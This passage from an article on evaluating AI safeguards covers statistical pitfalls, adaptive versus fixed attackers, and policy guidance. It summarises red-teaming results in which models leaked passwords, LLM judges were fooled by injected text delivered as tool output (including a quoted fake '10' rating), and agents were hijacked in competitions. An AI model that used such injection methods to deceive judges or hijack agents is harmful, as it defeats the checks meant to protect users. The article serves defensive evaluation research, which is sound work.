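If a test finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, since solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. With no failures in 100 cases, the upper bound is about 3%. For very small samples, the equation has to be solved exactly. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and target in Security Arena had five contests, and five contests without a failure are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. Jain and colleagues warn against treating such zeros as guarantees of robustness.

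They also repeated two of their most striking results with more contests. Claude Opus 4.6 had given away a password in 9 of 15 contests (60%), and did so in 30 of 60 (50%) in the larger test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted a weak paper in 8 of 15 (53%), and did so in 26 of 60 (43%) in the larger test. Both rates fell, as expected for results chosen because they were extreme, but the differences from the other models remained.

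Requests also vary in difficulty, which a single average hides. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accounts for this with mixed models, a form of regression that can separate sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is. NIST used them in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A benchmark with several attackers could use the same method to estimate how much of the variation comes from the attacker.

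### Searching on one set and scoring on another

An attack looks better on the items used to find it than on new ones. Suppose an attacker tries seven prompts on the same 20 items, and each prompt has a true success rate of 30%. On average, the best-scoring prompt will succeed on about 44% of those items by luck, but on only 30% of new ones. Scoring the chosen prompt on a separate set of items removes this bias.

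Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, combined fixed and adaptive tests in a study of models that act as judges. They asked whether a judge is harder to fool if the text it assesses arrives as tool output, which models are supposed to trust less than a user's message. In one task, the judge marks answers to school maths problems, and the attacker tries to get a "correct" verdict without giving a solution.

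The experiment combined an adaptive search with a fixed final test. For each judge and prompt layout, three attacker models each ran six searches of seven rounds. In each round, the attacker proposed a piece of text, the program tried it on 20 problems, and the attacker then received the success rate and some of the judge's replies. The program then tested the best text from each search, unchanged, on 60 other problems, and only those counted towards the result.

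Across all the tasks and models, the tool format clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. On the maths task, for example, the average success rate against GPT-5.4 was 28% when everything was in the user's message and 60% with the tool format.

Results varied a great deal between searches. With GPT-5.4's instructions in the system message, the average was 43%, but the best quarter of searches reached about 90% or more. A benchmark that ran one search per model could easily rank two models by luck. Gros and Gleave therefore report the average and the 75th percentile, and their confidence intervals account for variation between searches as well as between problems.

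A small change in the scoring program also had a large effect. In another task, the judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and the program took the first rating it found in the reply. If the judge quoted a fake "10" from the attacker's text and then gave its own rating of 1, the program recorded a 10. Gros and Gleave switched to the last rating and ran the searches again, because the old attacks had been optimised for the old rule. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with everything in the user's message, fell from 81% to 1%.

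This kind of split suits attacks that are meant to work on many items. CAISI split its tasks in the same way when it attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. If an attacker instead gets 20 attempts at each request separately, no split is needed, because success on that request is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. But any strategies the attacker starts with should come from other requests.

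### Keeping attackers current

An attacker that never changes becomes too weak as targets improve, but replacing it breaks the comparison with earlier results. Running the new attacker on an old target as well restores that comparison.

In an invented example, last year's model failed 20% of requests against last year's attacker, and this year's model fails 30% against a new one. The failure rate rose because the new attacker is stronger. When the evaluator runs it on last year's model, that model fails 45%, so this year's model is 15 percentage points better against the same attacker. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 doesn't include a run of the newer attacker on the older model.

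The old target has to remain available, which is hard to guarantee for a hosted model, so a benchmark can include one or two open-weight models as permanent reference targets. It can also keep an old open-weight attacker, with its instructions and settings unchanged, alongside the latest attacker.

Several attackers find more successful inputs than a single attacker does. In Security Arena, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them did alone, although they also had three times as many contests.

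The saved attacks form a second fixed set, which grows over time. Attacks found on the most robust models may be the most useful to save. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and all 13 failed at least once. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Any ranking based on the saved attacks should leave out the models used to find them, as MLCommons normally does.

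A saved set of attacks can also be too hard to rank agents. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues built a fixed benchmark from competition attacks that succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. Success rates that high can't separate the agents, so the benchmark would need another measure, such as the number of attempts needed.

When saved attacks stop working, the target may have become safer, or the attacks may no longer suit it. Gros and Gleave replayed their maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning turned on. Success fell from 97% to 27% with the tool format, and from 71% to 25% with everything in the user's message. But the searches for these attacks had been run with reasoning off, and they acknowledge that attacks developed for the new setting might show a different pattern.

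### Measuring harm to ordinary use

The benchmark should also test every version of the target on ordinary tasks with no attack, as AgentDojo does. These should include tasks that look suspicious, such as a harmless question inside a role-play or a real office email that asks the agent to do something.

A defence may do harm even if the test finds no significant loss, because a small test can miss a large loss. An equivalence test is better. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable change in advance and checks whether the confidence interval lies within that limit. Gros and Gleave set the limit at five percentage points for the maths task. For a target that completes 95% of ordinary tasks, an equivalence test with that limit needs about 325 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of passing a defence that does no harm.

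Their harmless cases also helped explain an attack result. When Qwen3-8B judged pairs of ordinary answers, it preferred the weaker one 16% of the time with a normal layout and 33% with the tool format. The tool format made it a worse judge even without an attacker, so some of its 53% failure rate under attack may reflect general confusion.

Retries matter for ordinary users too. In the competition attached to Security Arena, the median team's defended agent gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of harmless topics on the first attempt and 99.1% within three attempts. The first-attempt figure better measures inconvenience, because many people won't ask again.

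Success rates for individual tasks show where a defence helps. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the paper-review scenario it fell from 13 of 45 contests to none, but in the password scenario it stayed at 18 of 45. A developer who saw only the average might expect the paragraph to protect passwords.

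### What official guidance asks for

UK AISI lists three kinds of evidence that developers might gather about their safeguards: red-teaming exercises, static evaluations on existing datasets, and automated robustness tests that use AI. It recommends involving third parties and reassessing the safeguards regularly, for example as new jailbreaks appear. It followed this in May 2025 with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are good enough.

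In the United States, CAISI made the most direct statement in its January 2025 post on its attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing that evaluations "need to be adaptive". The post explains that evaluators should use attacks optimised for the system they are testing. In its later post on the red-teaming competition, CAISI says that security evaluations need to "constantly evolve and adapt". Neither statement requires an attacker that reads each reply during the final test, and CAISI had frozen its own attacks on Claude by then.

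Guidance on automated benchmarks offers less on combining fixed and adaptive tests. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduces a NIST draft on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. CAISI acknowledges that these benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, limits its scope further by excluding adversarial testing of safeguards, even when it is automated.

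NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December 2026 on its draft taxonomy, which focuses on attacks on agents. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to NIST, the centre is also seeking comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

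The European Union has the most detailed commitments, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Companies that sign it agree to several things that bear on adaptive testing:

- Their safeguards will be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples.
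- Their evaluations will test the safeguards under such pressure and take into account the probability that their effectiveness will change.
- Their testers will match the ability of relevant misusers to draw out what a model can do.
- They won't train models on independent evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps to keep private test sets useful.

These commitments don't specify whether the attacker must see the target's replies. A company could try to meet the commitment on adversarial pressure with a large fixed set of jailbreaks. The commitment to match real misusers is harder to meet that way, because they can read a chatbot's answers and try again.

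The companies also agree to describe to the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples would help a reader understand the method but are far too few to check a success rate. The success curve for each arm would be more informative.

### Should public leaderboards use adaptive attackers?

MLCommons and FAR.AI both leave adaptive attackers out of their public benchmarks, which keeps the test the same for every model. A ranking from adaptive attacks also depends on how well the search for attacks went against each model, and it can depend on the choice of attacker. Claude Opus 5's ranking, for example, reversed between two trained attackers.

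Another problem with public rankings based on human attackers is that people choose which models to attack and for how long. A challenge run by UK AISI and Gray Swan ranked 22 models by the share of chats that led to a successful attack. Two joined late and faced fewer attempts. One of these, known only as Orion, ranked just ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, at 4.64% to 4.75%. That difference could be due to chance, even with tens of thousands of chats for each model. Gray Swan cautions that the overall rate "doesn't capture the full security picture".

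Supporters of adaptive testing reply that identical prompts aren't an equal test either. A fixed set may happen to target one model's weaknesses, or a developer may have trained on it. Gros and Gleave chose an automated search because they worried that attacks borrowed from earlier work or written by hand would test some prompt layouts harder than others, whereas a search can spend similar effort on each. Adaptive attackers are also more useful for testing the most robust models, against which fixed attacks often all fail. CAISI considers competitions particularly valuable for models that resist known static attacks.

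The disagreement is therefore about whether to keep the prompts or the attacker's effort the same across models. Equal effort is closer to what a real attacker would do, but it gives a noisier ranking. That is a reason to publish the fixed and adaptive results in separate columns rather than average them. The adaptive column should list the attacker, its budget and the date, and every new model should get as many searches as the earlier ones. Models whose uncertainty intervals overlap heavily should share a rank.

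Cost is a weaker objection at this scale. With 300 requests and 20 attempts per request, the three arms together need at most 18,000 queries to the target, compared with 60,000 in the first stage of FAR.AI's fixed test. The attacker model and human checks would add to the cost, and repeated searches would multiply it. FAR.AI was also looking for a single jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain, which is harder to find. A leaderboard could limit the expense by running the fixed test on every model and the adaptive test only on those that do well, as long as it doesn't present models that weren't given the adaptive test as safer.
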